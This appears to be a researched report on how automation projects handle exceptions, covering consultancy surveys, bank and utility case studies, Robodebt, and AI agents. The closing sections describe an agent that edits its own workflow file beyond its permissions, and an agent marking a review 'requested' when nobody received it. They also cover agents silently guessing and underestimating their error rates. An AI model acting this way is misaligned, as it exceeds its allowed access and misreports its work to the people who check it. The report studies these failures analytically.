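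McKinsey does not name the bank or explain exactly what the percentages are shares of. It lists problems that often cause results like this, including poor input data, too many variations between clients, and procedures that staff follow but that are missing from the documents. A bot built from the documents will stop on such cases or get them wrong.

The same article describes a professional-services firm where the link to exceptions is clearer. The firm wanted to automate the work of a team of 20 and save 60% of its workforce costs. The team turned out to serve hundreds of customers, each with its own requirements for creating and submitting transactions, and to use more than five input systems with different formats. The resulting design had hundreds of variations, still needed people to step in at several points, and was very hard to maintain. The firm abandoned it and had its IT department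 connect the systems by conventional means.

A third company, a large financial-services organisation, had already put bots into its back-office operations. They performed badly and disrupted the staff's routines, and employees could not find out how the new tools were meant to work together. The company withdrew its project teams one by one, and the staff went back to processing everything by hand. McKinsey blames a failure to manage change, but bots that perform badly would cause problems even for well-prepared staff.

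McKinsey also estimates that about half of automation programmes deliver value in some areas, but only a handful have the effect at scale that their business cases promised. Like the EY figure, this comes from a consultancy's experience with its own clients. But it measures something different, since a programme that fell short of its business case may still be running. Citing both figures as evidence that half of all projects fail would conflate cancelled projects with those that produced small savings.

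### Programmes that stay small

Surveys about scaling count a company's bots, so they are even less informative about abandonment. The best known come from Deloitte, another consultancy. In Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?*, based on a 2017 survey, only 3% of organisations had reached 50 or more robots. Deloitte asked 424 people "Are you familiar with RPA?" and offered answers ranging from not knowing about it to already having 50 or more robots.

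Nearly half of the respondents had not started using RPA; 14% of the sample were not familiar with it and 33% had only heard about it. Another 30% had investigated it or built a trial with up to five robots. The 3% rises to about 6% if we count only respondents who had at least investigated RPA. That is still a small share, but many of these companies had only just begun.

Later surveys found that larger shares of organisations had more than 50 robots. Deloitte's *The robots are waiting* reported 4% in 2018, from a sample of 530 business leaders according to Deloitte's *Robotic roll outs reap results*. Deloitte's *Automation with intelligence* reported 8% for 2019, and Deloitte's 2020 report of the same title reported 13%.

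| Survey year | Respondents | What counted as scale | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 424 | 50 or more robots | 3% |
| 2018 | 530 | More than 50 robots | 4% |
| 2019 | 523 | 51 or more automations | 8% |
| 2020 | 441 | 51 or more automations | 13% |

The share doubled between 2018 and 2019, but Deloitte switched from counting robots to counting automations over the same period. One robot can run several automations, so the change in unit may explain some of the rise. The increase from 8% to 13% is easier to believe. By then, 73% of respondents had started automating, and about one in six of those had more than 50 automations.

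Forrester, a research firm, uses a lower threshold. Its *Use These First Principles To Succeed With Robotic Process Automation In 2020* reports that only 52% of enterprises had got beyond their first ten bots. ISG's *More than Half of Enterprises Are Still in the Early Stages* describes an "RPA wall" at 10 to 20 automated processes. A company that stops at ten bots hasn't necessarily failed, though. A medium-sized company may have no more than ten processes large and regular enough to be worth automating. Others could expand but decide not to, like the firm described earlier that cut most of its invoice staff and then declined to automate anything else with RPA.

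There is also some evidence that companies keep spending on RPA when it goes more slowly than they had hoped. In the 2017 Deloitte survey, 63% of those who had implemented it said it took longer than expected, yet 78% planned to increase their investment. Only 32 people answered the question about expectations. In a survey by Pega, which sells automation software, 50% of respondents thought deployment took longer and was harder than expected, and 41% were spending more than expected on maintenance. The average deployment took 18 months, which is hard to reconcile with EY's two to four weeks for a simple process, unless Pega's respondents were counting everything from the first proposal onwards.

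Bots that stay in use may save less than their owners think. Forrester's *The State Of RPA Maturity In Asia Pacific* surveyed 45 companies, and more than half called the value they got from RPA "measurable" but not "significant". In 2020, 36% of the organisations that Deloitte classed as beyond the pilot stage had not estimated how long their automation would take to pay for itself. More than half of the 479 executives surveyed in Deloitte (2022) had not calculated the reduction in costs. HUD's inspectors discovered only by interviewing users that the department had overstated its savings, and a company that has never calculated its savings is unlikely to notice that they are smaller than it thinks.

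### AI and agent projects

The corresponding figures for AI are newer. Two often appear together, one a forecast and the other from a survey of projects that mostly did not involve agents.

Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The press release also includes a poll about investment in agentic AI, taken among 3,412 people who attended a Gartner webinar. In it, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly, 42% had invested conservatively, 8% had not invested, and the rest were waiting or unsure. These answers don't indicate how many projects will be cancelled, so the poll doesn't support the 40% figure.

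Gartner's analyst, Anushree Verma, said that most of the projects were early experiments driven by hype. Her other main reason was that the models of the time could not reliably pursue complex business goals or follow subtle instructions. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this part of her argument is now weaker, and the deadline is still a year away. Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling agents had real ones, while many others had renamed existing chatbots or RPA products. If so, some of the cancelled "agent" projects will be relabelled RPA projects.

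S&P Global, a financial data company, reported in May 2025 that the share of surveyed companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives before production had risen from 17% to 42% in a year (S&P Global, 2025). The average organisation scrapped 46% of its projects after the proof of concept, a small trial version built to see whether an idea works.

S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) reports on a survey of 1,006 respondents conducted in October and November 2024. Respondents estimated, to the best of their knowledge, what percentage of "AI projects in proof of concept" their organisation had abandoned before production. The question covers all kinds of AI, without singling out back-office work or agents, and excludes projects retired after launch.

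Scrapping a trial can be sensible, since trials are meant to test whether an idea is worth pursuing. A company that tests 20 ideas cheaply, drops 12 and puts eight into use would be among the 42%. S&P Global's other results partly fit this picture, as the share of organisations with generative AI in production rose from 41% to 60% in the same year. But S&P Global itself thinks companies were rushing. It also found that, for every objective it asked about, fewer companies reported a positive effect from generative AI than a year earlier, so the increase in abandoned trials probably isn't just a sign of healthy experimentation.

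Before its forecast on agents, Gartner had also predicted that companies would drop at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025, according to the trade publication APMdigest. The S&P Global average of 46% is higher, but it does not confirm the forecast because it includes other kinds of AI.

Evidence on agents since then shows disappointment more than cancellation. Gartner (2025) reported in October on a survey of managers responsible for marketing technology. Among those with agents in pilots or production, 45% said vendors' agents did not deliver the promised business performance. Marketing is not back-office work, however, and managers may keep agents that fall short of vendors' promises. In June 2026 Brian Hopkins of Forrester wrote in *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* that most enterprises were chasing agentic AI and "almost none have caught it".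 He was describing investment that had not led to use at scale, which resembles the small RPA programmes more than a wave of cancellations.

### How far exceptions explain abandonment

Exceptions were clearly one reason the professional-services firm in McKinsey's account abandoned its project. Each customer with its own format meant either another variation to program or more cases for people to handle, and the firm gave up when it had too many of both. Something similar probably happened at the bank, although McKinsey's account of it is less specific.

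The audits point mostly to other causes. HUD finished one bot too late, cut back the plan for another, and built a third to do what mail merge already did. IRS staff didn't have to use theirs. The inspectors mention one live HUD bot that gave inaccurate results, and its user said the office might go back to doing the work by hand. But many of HUD's bots had easy jobs, such as sending reminders, which should produce few exceptions. Much more can go wrong with an invoice or claims bot, so the mix of causes there could be quite different.

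HUD's record-keeping also made it difficult to detect exceptions. Its RPA system could store logs of each bot's successes and failures in one place, but the department had not been keeping them, and neither its officials nor its contractor had noticed. Without those logs, nobody could have calculated an exception rate for the programme. If an office stopped using a bot because it kept failing, the records would not have shown the reason.

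Surveys have a similar problem. Deloitte's 2020 list of barriers to scaling includes cost, skills, resistance to change and lack of IT readiness, but not exceptions. The top barrier every year was process fragmentation, where a process passes between departments and systems that work in different ways. This is partly a management problem, but it also causes exceptions, because each department may fill in the same form differently. Forrester (2019) likewise lists business cases, governance, organisational alignment and culture as the reasons for the struggle to scale. A consultant could describe the professional-services firm's project under at least two of these headings without mentioning its hundreds of variations.

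Cost is the most misleading of these labels, because exceptions appear in the budget as staff time. In the earlier worked example, the invoice department's bot would complete 77% of invoices, with an exception rate of 23%, but reduce staff hours by only 9%. A manager who first estimated the saving from the share of invoices automated, and then from the hours, would see the estimate shrink almost exactly as the bank's did. McKinsey doesn't say that the bank made this mistake, but a company in that position could correctly cancel the project for lack of business value even though the underlying cause was the exceptions.

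A survey on broken bots provides more direct evidence. Tricentis, which sells software testing and RPA tools, paid Forrester's consulting arm to run it. QA Financial's *Software test automation key to firms success in scaling RPA* reports that the respondents were 271 decision-makers at American enterprises that already used RPA. Tricentis' *Study finds a significant impact of ineffective bot resiliency* (2020) reports that bots broke at least once a week at 45% of firms, and employees had to do the work by hand in the meantime. Tricentis was promoting bots that break less often, so it had an interest in the result. Still, all of these firms had existing RPA programmes, which suggests that many companies put up with frequent failures instead of abandoning the software.

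Exceptions therefore seem to explain a good number of the projects that companies stop during development, especially when a process has many customers or formats. They probably also limit how far some programmes expand. They explain few of the documented cases of finished bots that nobody used. In those cases, poor choices about what to automate and a failure to check the results mattered more. This judgement rests on about a dozen described cases, most of them from consultants or two government agencies, and good exception logs from cancelled projects could overturn it.

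The evidence on AI projects is even thinner. When S&P Global asked about the challenges organisations face with AI, the most common answers were confidence in accuracy and budget limits, each named by 29% of respondents. Skill shortages and resistance from staff and customers were close behind. Respondents who lack confidence in a system's accuracy may worry more about the wrong answers it gives without warning than about the cases it hands back to them. An organisation could abandon a project over such undetected errors even if the exception rate looked good at the time.

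## Who resolves the exceptions

An organisation that keeps its bots also needs people to resolve the cases where the bots stop. These may be the clerks who used to do the whole job, a central automation team, the software vendor's staff or an outsourced workforce. Sometimes the organisation leaves the problem to the customer or citizen instead. The choice affects how well exceptions can be resolved and whether the time spent on them appears in the organisation's accounts.

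### Five possible resolvers

When a supplier bills 23.00 for lamps ordered at 20.00, the obvious person to resolve the exception is the accounts clerk who matched invoices before the firm installed the bot. She knows the supplier and which buyer to ask about the price, and she can correct the order or dispute the bill. But she usually cannot change the bot, so if the firm has 40 other orders with the same outdated price, she will get the same exception 40 more times. Her department already had her on its payroll, so the cost of her time is easy to overlook.

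A central automation team can read the logs, rewrite a rule or repair a bot after a screen changes. It knows less about the invoice, and has to ask someone in purchasing whether 23.00 is the right price. The team's salaries usually come out of the automation budget, so its time is more likely to be counted as a cost of the bots.

The vendor's staff know the software best, and only they can change the product itself, but they know the least about the organisation's suppliers and unwritten rules. The organisation pays them through a contract, as the hospital did when it hired its vendor to monitor its billing bot.

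An outsourced or offshore team typically works from written instructions. It can resolve the cases those instructions cover but has to send the others back, so it suits exceptions that are common and similar to one another. If the client pays by the case, the provider has little reason to help reduce the number of exceptions.

Customers often know the facts better than anyone in the organisation. The lamp supplier, for example, knows why it charged 23.00. But customers cannot change the bot and may not know it exists. They are also the cheapest option for the organisation because it does not pay them, however much of their time it takes.

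Some exceptions need more than one of these people. After a crash, for instance, one person may have to repair the bot while another sorts out the half-finished invoices.

### Two controllers and 300 bots

A 2015 case study by Willcocks and colleagues describes a large European energy supplier, anonymous at its own request, where two people controlled 300 bots that did the work of about 600 employees. The RPA vendor Blue Prism sponsored the study, as well as the same researchers' work on Xchanging. Some of the most enthusiastic comments come from people who worked for the utility's RPA supplier, one of whom called the utility's programme "truly stunning".

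The utility began with a handful of bots on one process in the mid-2000s. In 2008 its residential business planned to license ten, mainly to learn how to use the technology. It had 85 by 2012 and 300 by 2014. By May 2015 the bots handled about a million transactions a month in some 25 processes, including billing and meter management. This was between a fifth and a quarter of the company's back-office work. About 2,500 people in the same country still worked on business processes.

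One early project dealt with meter readings. The company needed four readings a year from each of its millions of residential customers, and thousands arrived every day. An old mainframe system rejected any that looked impossible, such as a reading lower than the previous quarter's. Between 25 and 30 people corrected the rejected readings, some by a fixed rule and others by judgment. The bots took over the corrections that followed a rule and passed the others back to people. The bots were therefore handling the mainframe's exceptions and leaving their own to operations staff.

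The business case called for about 60% fewer staff on this work, which would leave 10 to 12 people. Willcocks and colleagues call the project highly successful, but they don't report how many people worked on the readings afterwards.

People who understood meters or bills, not the two controllers, had to settle the exceptions that needed judgment. The controllers planned each day's work, decided which jobs should run first and activated the right number of bots for each. They also coordinated the reports of exceptions, told operations staff when they noticed something odd, and passed requests for changes to the developers.

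Two people could not have both run the bots and resolved the exceptions. If just 1% of the million monthly transactions needed a person, there would be 10,000 exceptions a month. Two controllers working 160 hours a month each would have less than two minutes for each exception, with no time left to run the bots. At Xchanging's rate of 7%, and the 15 minutes per exception assumed in the invoice example, the exceptions would take 17,500 hours a month, or the work of about 109 people. The utility's exception rate was probably much lower, because it chose processes with few exceptions, but the case study doesn't give it.

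The ratio of two to 300 is therefore a measure of scheduling. An executive at an RPA supplier, quoted in the study, says that the controllers replaced seven to ten managers, since a human workforce might need a team leader for every 10 or 20 people. Managers are the right group to compare them with. Even as a count of the people who ran the bots, two is too low. The central team had about nine members, including four developers, and three other business units had teams of two to four people each, for a total of 15 to 21 people, not counting anyone who resolved exceptions.

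The vendor's staff made up about 80% of the automation team at first, but only 20% nine months later, when the utility was automating its fifth process. After that they mostly gave advice and helped with upgrades or unusually complex systems. This makes sense if the hard part of the job is knowing the company's own processes, and the utility preferred to recruit its developers from operations staff for the same reason.

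Bots did not always reduce the number of people working on a problem. The utility had been sending some bills up to two years late. It brought in hundreds of extra staff to deal with them and used bots for some of the exceptions, and together they cut the backlog by more than two thirds. Willcocks and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the bots is difficult to separate from that of the extra people, training and management attention.

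### What happened to the clerks' work

The utility study is mostly about the people who ran the bots. Two other case studies cover the staff who worked beside the bots in more detail.

*What Do You See in Your Bot* (Oshri and Plugge, 2021) is a study of KAS Bank, a Dutch bank that looks after investments for institutions. The researchers interviewed 15 people at the bank and read its process documents and reports. The bank began using RPA in 2016 to cut costs, and by the time of the study it had automated 20 processes with five bots.

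A bank wanted a bot to handle 2,000 payment transactions a week. In an early trial, 20% of transactions became exceptions, a rate that would have left staff about 400 to repair each week. Most exceptions came from missing or incorrect data, such as letters in a field meant for numbers. The bot listed the exceptions in a report, and operations staff went through the list.

The clerks used to check the incoming data, decide where it belonged and type it in. After the bots took over most of the steps, the clerks had to work out from a bot's report what had gone wrong and repair that one item, often with little access to the original data. They also had to check the bots' finished reports before sending them to clients. Staff had previously known whom to ask when a handover between departments was unclear, but now they were no longer sure who was responsible for what.

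Some staff benefited from the change. They traced exceptions back to their causes, worked with the developers to prevent them and moved into process improvement. The bank also created "process champions", who trained colleagues and reviewed every two months which tasks the bots had failed to complete. Other staff found the repair work discouraging and looked for different jobs. Oshri and Plugge report hardly any redundancies but don't say how many staff were in each group. They interviewed managers, IT staff, process designers and process specialists, so the accounts of unhappy data-entry staff are probably second-hand.

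In *When robots join our team*, Waizenegger and Techatassanasoontorn (2022) studied a New Zealand financial institution that had deployed 60 bots since 2016. They interviewed 18 people between August and December 2019 and watched a process controller at work. When a bot broke down during the observation, the controller had to work with the process manager and a colleague from the automation team to find the cause.

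The researchers identified four attitudes among employees. Some saw the bots as a burden and a threat, some as tools, some as teammates, and some as a way to improve the quality of their work. The researchers give no estimate of how common each attitude was. Half of the interviewees belonged to the automation team, and only five were current users of the bots. The researchers met the head of that team first and found the other interviewees by referral, which may have led them to the more cooperative employees.

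The users disagreed about the bots. One said she enjoyed her job a lot more now that a bot handled a process she had dreaded, and she even sent Christmas cards on its behalf. Another worked on the step after a bot's and had to recheck everything it produced. If something went wrong, she said, "I get the blame too". She had become responsible for the bot's work as well as her own, though she couldn't change the bot. A manager in the business said that his staff brought him at least two or three problems a week to take back to the automation team. His approval officers double-checked the bots' entries because the bots sometimes made mistakes.

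One team used the time that the bots saved to take over reports and other tasks from neighbouring teams, rather than to do more interesting work.

Waizenegger and Techatassanasoontorn also found that the clerks' knowledge mattered before the first exception occurred. Some employees who feared for their jobs left out details when the automation team asked how they worked, and mentioned their shortcuts only after the bot turned out to be slower than they were. Bots built on incomplete descriptions took longer or produced too many exceptions, which gave those employees a good reason not to use them. Distance caused a similar problem for the institution, which first worked with a vendor in India, ended the arrangement partly because the vendor's automation was very poorly built, and then hired a consultancy in New Zealand.

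A survey of retraining covers more people in less depth. Venermo, Lampi and colleagues (2022), in *Employees' challenges and needs for reskilling when working with software robots*, asked 202 American workers what they found challenging about software robots and what they had needed to learn. About 42% said they had learned programming skills, and roughly 70% had learned some technical skill related to the software. Another 17% had needed no specific new skills.

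Handling errors was a challenge in 42 of the answers, but only 18 mentioned learning to troubleshoot. Several people had to wait for a support team whenever the robot failed. One wrote that correcting its mistakes "puts me behind on my work". Others checked its output even when they had found no errors.

Venermo and colleagues recruited these people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, so the respondents may have been unusually comfortable with computers. Their jobs ranged from schoolteacher to software developer, and the survey's definition of a software robot included programs that look for trends in data. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much programming an invoice clerk has to learn.

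The studies suggest that the work became more skilled for some people, more intense for others, and probably both for a few. The evidence that it became more intense is weaker, because nobody timed the work before and after or counted how many exceptions each person handled. Waizenegger and Techatassanasoontorn cite an earlier case study in which some staff reported a heavier workload and less autonomy after RPA was introduced, but that study also relied on employees' own accounts.

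### The same technology on two floors of a bank

A much older study has the staffing and pay figures that the RPA studies lack. In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied two departments of one of the 20 largest American banks, which they call Cabot Bank. They did 25 interviews with workers and managers over 15 months, watched each department for about ten hours and obtained the bank's records of productivity and wages.

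The bank's downstairs department processed 2.8 million deposited cheques a day. About 3% needed individual attention and went upstairs as exceptions. Some would overdraw an account, some had been stopped by the customer, and some were large enough to need a signature check. In 1994 the bank introduced cameras that photographed every cheque and software that read the amounts. Staff on both floors could then look at the images on a screen instead of searching through boxes of paper.

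Downstairs, managers followed a standard plan from the equipment vendor. Proof machine operators had each prepared cheques, typed in the amounts and worked out why a deposit did not balance. The bank split this job among three groups. One removed staples and turned the cheques the right way round, another typed in the amounts that the software could not read, and the third investigated deposits that did not balance.

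The last two of these jobs are also exception work, since the software could read only about 57% of cheques in 1999. A fast typist read the amount in figures and passed anything doubtful to a slower colleague, who could see the whole cheque. The computer recorded the typists' speed, and the bank paid bonuses for speed and accuracy. Managers also adjusted how readily the software rejected a cheque, because correcting a misread amount later took a lot of work.

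Managers asked the upstairs clerks what irritated them. Each group of clerks then handled one type of exception. A customer who wrote several cheques and then stopped them could set off an overdraft exception, a stop-payment exception and a signature check, so three clerks might each have to search for the same piece of paper. The bank could wrongly charge the customer two fees, and no one clerk knew everything that had happened. The staff suggested dividing the work by customer account instead. The bank gave them 80 hours of training and made each clerk responsible for every kind of exception on a set of accounts.

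| | Downstairs (deposits) | Upstairs (exceptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs before | One broad job | Several narrow jobs |
| Jobs after | Three narrow jobs | One broad job |
| Average hourly pay before, in 1998 dollars | $10.03 | $10.64 |
| Hourly pay in 1998 | $9.51 for preparing cheques, $11.00 for balancing, up to $13.50 for the best typists | $13.50 on average |
| Staff | From 67 to 53 per million cheques | From 650 to 470 for 65,000 exceptions a day |

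The bank reorganised its exceptions department before the cameras were ready, which helps separate the effect of job design from that of the technology. Staff numbers fell from 650 to 530 with the reorganisation, and had fallen to 470 a year after the images arrived. The new division of work therefore accounted for 120 of the 180 posts lost, or two thirds. Managers might not have reorganised if they had not been expecting the cameras, and this is only one bank. But other banks introduced the same kind of imaging and kept their exception jobs narrow, which is good evidence that the technology did not dictate the result.

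The tasks themselves partly limited how managers could divide the work. An overdraft and a stopped cheque on the same account are often parts of one problem, so one person should ideally see both. Removing a staple doesn't help a clerk read bad handwriting, so there is less reason to give one person both tasks. Autor and colleagues think this is partly why one floor combined tasks into broader jobs while the other split them up. An invoice department might similarly give each clerk all the exceptions from certain suppliers, since a missing order number and a wrong price may have the same cause.

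The work upstairs became more skilled and, by one measure, more intense. The average clerk handled 138 exceptions a day, up from 100, and average pay rose by 27% after inflation. The clerks may not have had to work harder, because they no longer spent much of the day looking for paper. Under the old system, the bank lost 30% of these staff every year, and one manager said that people "checked their brains at the door".

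### Whether automation frees staff for better work

Supporters of RPA often say that it takes over dull tasks and leaves people with more interesting work. Willcocks and colleagues, who had good access to the companies they studied, say this happened there, and in 2015 they reported seeing no internal layoffs directly caused by RPA. The claim is true of some people, including employees in the New Zealand and KAS Bank studies who were clearly better off.

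However, "internal" excludes outsourced workers, who handled about half of the utility's customer service processes, mostly in India. The company used bots to bring 5 to 10% of its back-office volume back in-house because this was cheaper than paying the Indian provider. That created no new jobs at home, and the study does not follow what happened to the people in India who had been doing the work. The utility's business cases also counted cuts in outsourced staff as savings. Waizenegger and Techatassanasoontorn cite other studies that found redundancies after RPA.

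The figure of 600 people's work is also weak evidence of how many employees moved to better jobs. In its business cases, the utility counted as benefits the hires it avoided, the staff it moved to other work and the outsourced posts it cut. Willcocks and colleagues do not say how the 600 divides among these. The bots also did some work that no employee had done before, such as sending customers more frequent updates.

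At Cabot Bank the exception jobs clearly improved, but not everyone got one. According to *Upstairs Downstairs* (2002), a shorter account by Autor, Levy and Murnane for a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston magazine, almost all of the 180 lost posts had been held by people with no education beyond high school. The bank cut the posts by not replacing people who left. It then began to recruit college graduates for the broader jobs, because managers found it hard to teach the ability to see a problem as a whole. The average job was better in 1998 than in 1994 partly because the bank was recruiting different people.

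Whether a clerk's job improves when a bot leaves her the harder cases depends on what she can do about them. The clerks at Cabot Bank gained training, pay and responsibility for a whole account, and the process champions at KAS Bank could get a bot changed. The New Zealand employee who had to recheck a bot's memos gained only responsibility. The evidence supports only the claim that automation gives managers a chance to create better jobs, and that only some of them take it.

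In all of these studies, the people for whom the change went badly are hard to reach. Someone who has left is unlikely to be in an interview sample, especially one that starts with the head of the automation team. An outsourced clerk in another country is even less likely to be included. The published cases therefore probably make the effect on staff look somewhat better than it was.

### Passing the work to citizens

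Australia's Robodebt scheme is the hardest case for the claim, because it relieved officials of routine checking by giving much of that work to people on benefits. The scheme began in 2015 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare. Software compared the income people had reported to the Department of Human Services with their earnings in tax office records. When the two didn't match, somebody had to find out why, much as a clerk does when an invoice doesn't match an order.

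Before Robodebt, officials resolved the exceptions themselves, according to the Royal Commission's report on the scheme, part of which is reprinted on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023). The department reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to supply exact payment details. The department demanded money, if at all, only after these steps.

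Robodebt left recipients to resolve the exceptions. According to the passage reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, they received an income figure for a period that might not match the dates they had worked. Unless they supplied details to contradict it, the system could automatically raise a debt against them, possibly with a 10% penalty. The aim, according to a line from the report quoted in Accountants Daily's *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*, was to reduce, and preferably remove, "human involvement at the DHS end".

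The income figure was often wrong because the software could spread a person's yearly earnings evenly across fortnights, a method known as income averaging. Benefits depended on what the person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her tax record shows $13,000, which averages to $500 a fortnight over the year, so she appears to have earned $500 in every fortnight for which she correctly reported nothing. According to the Law Society Journal, the key legal argument against the scheme was that it used this average as the only basis for a debt.

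The student knows when she worked, which helps in resolving the discrepancy, but she may not be able to prove it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that people often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, although the department had legal power to demand those documents itself. This shifted the work to former employees, who could ask an employer for records but had no power to compel an answer.

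Getting help was difficult too. AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* quotes the Commonwealth Ombudsman's findings that the letters at first left out the compliance helpline number, so people called the general lines and waited a long time. Reaching an employee did not always help. barnoldlaw (2022) reprints evidence from an earlier inquiry about a disability pensioner with a brain injury, whose case showed that staff could not override the automated process.

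If a recipient did not reply, the system treated the silence as agreement, and a discrepancy could become a debt without any official looking at it. The usual measure counts such cases as straight-through processing, but many were errors that only people outside the department had noticed.

The scheme could not have operated on the same scale with the old checks. It wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). At 20,000 files a year, compliance officers would have needed 19 years to review that many people's records. If we assume each person spent just five hours on calls and old payslips, the total was 1.9 million hours, or about 1,000 years of full-time work. The department did not have to pay for those hours at the time, however many there were.

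The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and the government ended it in 2020. That year the government also agreed to settle a class action for $1.8 billion in repayments and compensation, The New Daily (2024) reports. A business case that included recipients' time and the cost of mistakes would have looked very different from one based on officers' hours.

Asking customers to resolve exceptions can be fair. When a bank texts a customer about a suspicious payment, she can answer in seconds, and the bank can hold the payment until she does. The lamp supplier has its own invoice to hand and has a reason to reply because it wants the money. Robodebt gave people a task that could take days, and if they didn't do it, the department treated the computer's figure as correct. The unlawful use of averaging made this much worse, but even an accurate calculation would have produced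 some wrong debts for people who were ill, had moved house or had lost their records.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear way to seek a review, with a plain explanation of how the process works. It also recommended that the welfare agency, now called Services Australia, genuinely consult its frontline staff when designing new programmes. Those staff had spent years ringing recipients and employers about these discrepancies, and would have known how often there was an innocent explanation.

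## What changes when the software is an AI agent

A bot stops when none of its rules fits a case. An AI agent can try something else, so it hands fewer cases to people, but it completes some of the remaining cases incorrectly. People then spend less time resolving cases the software flagged and more time looking for errors it did not flag.

Suppose the lamp invoice arrives without an order number. The bot would treat it as an exception, but an agent can search the supplier's open orders. If it finds a single order for 100 lamps at 20.00, it can match the invoice to that order without a clerk's help. If it finds the two identical orders from the earlier example, 4417 and 4471, it may pick one, and a wrong guess would again go undetected.

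In the earlier worked example, the bot stopped on 1,500 of 10,000 invoices a month. Suppose an agent replaces it and finishes 1,200 of those 1,500, getting 1,080 right and 120 wrong. The exception rate falls from 15% to 3%, and the time staff spend on exceptions falls from 375 hours to 75. But the 9,700 completed invoices now include 120 new errors, or about one in 81. If staff check a random 10% of completed invoices, they will see about 12 of these errors. Checking all 9,700 for two minutes each would take 323 hours, which is more than the 300 hours the agent saved.

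The department would do better if the agent marked the 1,200 invoices on which it had to improvise. Staff could spend ten minutes on each and still save about 100 hours. This depends on the agent recognising when it is guessing.

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, found errors like the wrong lamp order when they let a language model carry out requests in a business application. The application's own checks blocked most unsafe actions but missed two changes to the wrong record, because the user had permission to make such changes and the data was in a valid format. Sohail and Haider's control system makes the model ask which record the user means and confirm sensitive actions. With it, the model completed 23 of 25 tasks and took no unsafe actions, compared with 17 of 25 tasks completed when they switched off safety layers. This was a small test by the system's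 developers, but any software that checks only permissions and formats will miss the same kind of error.

### When an agent should hand a case over

An agent that knew how likely it was to be wrong could escalate the doubtful cases. Let *p* be the chance that its answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches the error, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of a review. If the agent finishes the case alone, the expected loss is *pL*. If a person reviews it, the expected cost is *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + *c*. Review is therefore worth paying for when:

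*p*·*d*·*L* > *c*

Suppose a review costs $5, an uncaught error costs $500 and reviewers catch 80% of errors. The agent should then escalate any case with a chance of error above 5 / (0.8 × 500), or 1.25%. If an agent is right 98% of the time on some type of invoice and cannot tell which ones are doubtful, it should pass all of them to a person, because the 2% error rate is above the threshold.

The threshold depends on the amount at stake and on how many errors reviewers catch. It is about 0.03% if an error would cost $20,000 and 12.5% if it would cost $50, so a single confidence cut-off for every invoice makes little sense. If reviewers catch only 40% of errors, the threshold doubles from 1.25% to 2.5%, because each review is worth less.

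The burden of a review also depends on how busy the reviewer is. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of a procurement manager whose agents are handling different purchases. Two of them have paused with questions for the manager. If one keeps searching and finds the answer itself, the manager has more time for the other's question. In the paper's model, an agent with nothing else left to do should use the number of failed searches to decide whether to search again or ask. The paper also mentions that OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staff are busy.

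The rule works badly when the agent underestimates *p*. Suppose it estimates a 0.5% chance of error for each of 1,000 invoices when the true figure is 3%. It calculates that reviewing an invoice would prevent $2 of expected losses and cost $5, so it escalates none of them. About 30 errors go through and cost the firm $15,000. Reviewing all 1,000 invoices would have cost $5,000 and left six errors costing $3,000, so the agent's overconfidence cost the firm $7,000.

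If the agent always underestimates risk by the same factor, the firm can correct for it. Here the factor is six, so the firm could tell the agent to escalate at a stated risk of 0.21% instead of 1.25%. The firm would have to check a sample of finished cases to learn the factor. But no threshold will help if the agent is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a small model that hands hard cases to a stronger model instead of a person. In its simulations, the method failed when the small model's confidence did not match its accuracy. The paper leaves open whether current models' confidence signals are good enough for this.

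### Tracing a failure back to the plan

When an agent does stop, the error message may describe only the last failure, though the cause can be a bad plan made many steps earlier. Scripted bots don't have this problem because their programmers did the planning.

*SHIELDA* reviews 55 studies and lists 36 types of AI agent exception, grouped by which of 12 parts of the system they affect. It also records whether each type arises while the agent is reasoning and planning, while it is carrying out the plan, or in either phase. The table gives five of the types, with invented invoice examples.

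| Part | Exception | Phase | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Ambiguous goal | Planning | A manager says to "clear" old invoices, which could mean paying or deleting them |
| Planning | Faulty task structuring | Planning | The plan enters an invoice in a month that is already closed |
| Memory | Outdated memory | Either | The agent relies on last year's lamp price |
| Interface | Misclick | Execution | The agent clicks "reject" beside "approve" |
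| Task flow | Stopping too early | Either | The agent enters an invoice but never submits it for payment |

*SHIELDA* uses the word "exception" more broadly than this report does. An agent that relies on an outdated price may finish its task and leave an undetected error.

The researchers demonstrated their method on AutoPR, an agent that edits software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They asked it to add a reviewer to a proposed change and to put a note about the review in a project file. AutoPR tried to do this partly by editing the file that controls its own workflow, but GitHub blocked the edit because the agent didn't have permission to make it.

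The method first treats this as a problem with an outside system and retries, but every retry fails. It then takes the file's name from the error message and traces it back through the logs to AutoPR's original plan. This changes the diagnosis from a failed command to a faulty plan. AutoPR receives the request again, with an instruction to leave workflow files alone, and produces a plan that GitHub accepts.

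This is only one case. The researchers worded the request to provoke the failure, and they analysed the logs by hand instead of with the software meant for it. The recovery is also less convincing than they suggest. The reviewer they named was a made-up account, so AutoPR created a text file asking that account for a review and added a note that it had requested one. The researchers count this as a success. In an accounts department, it would be a problem if an agent marked an invoice "approval requested" when nobody had received the request.

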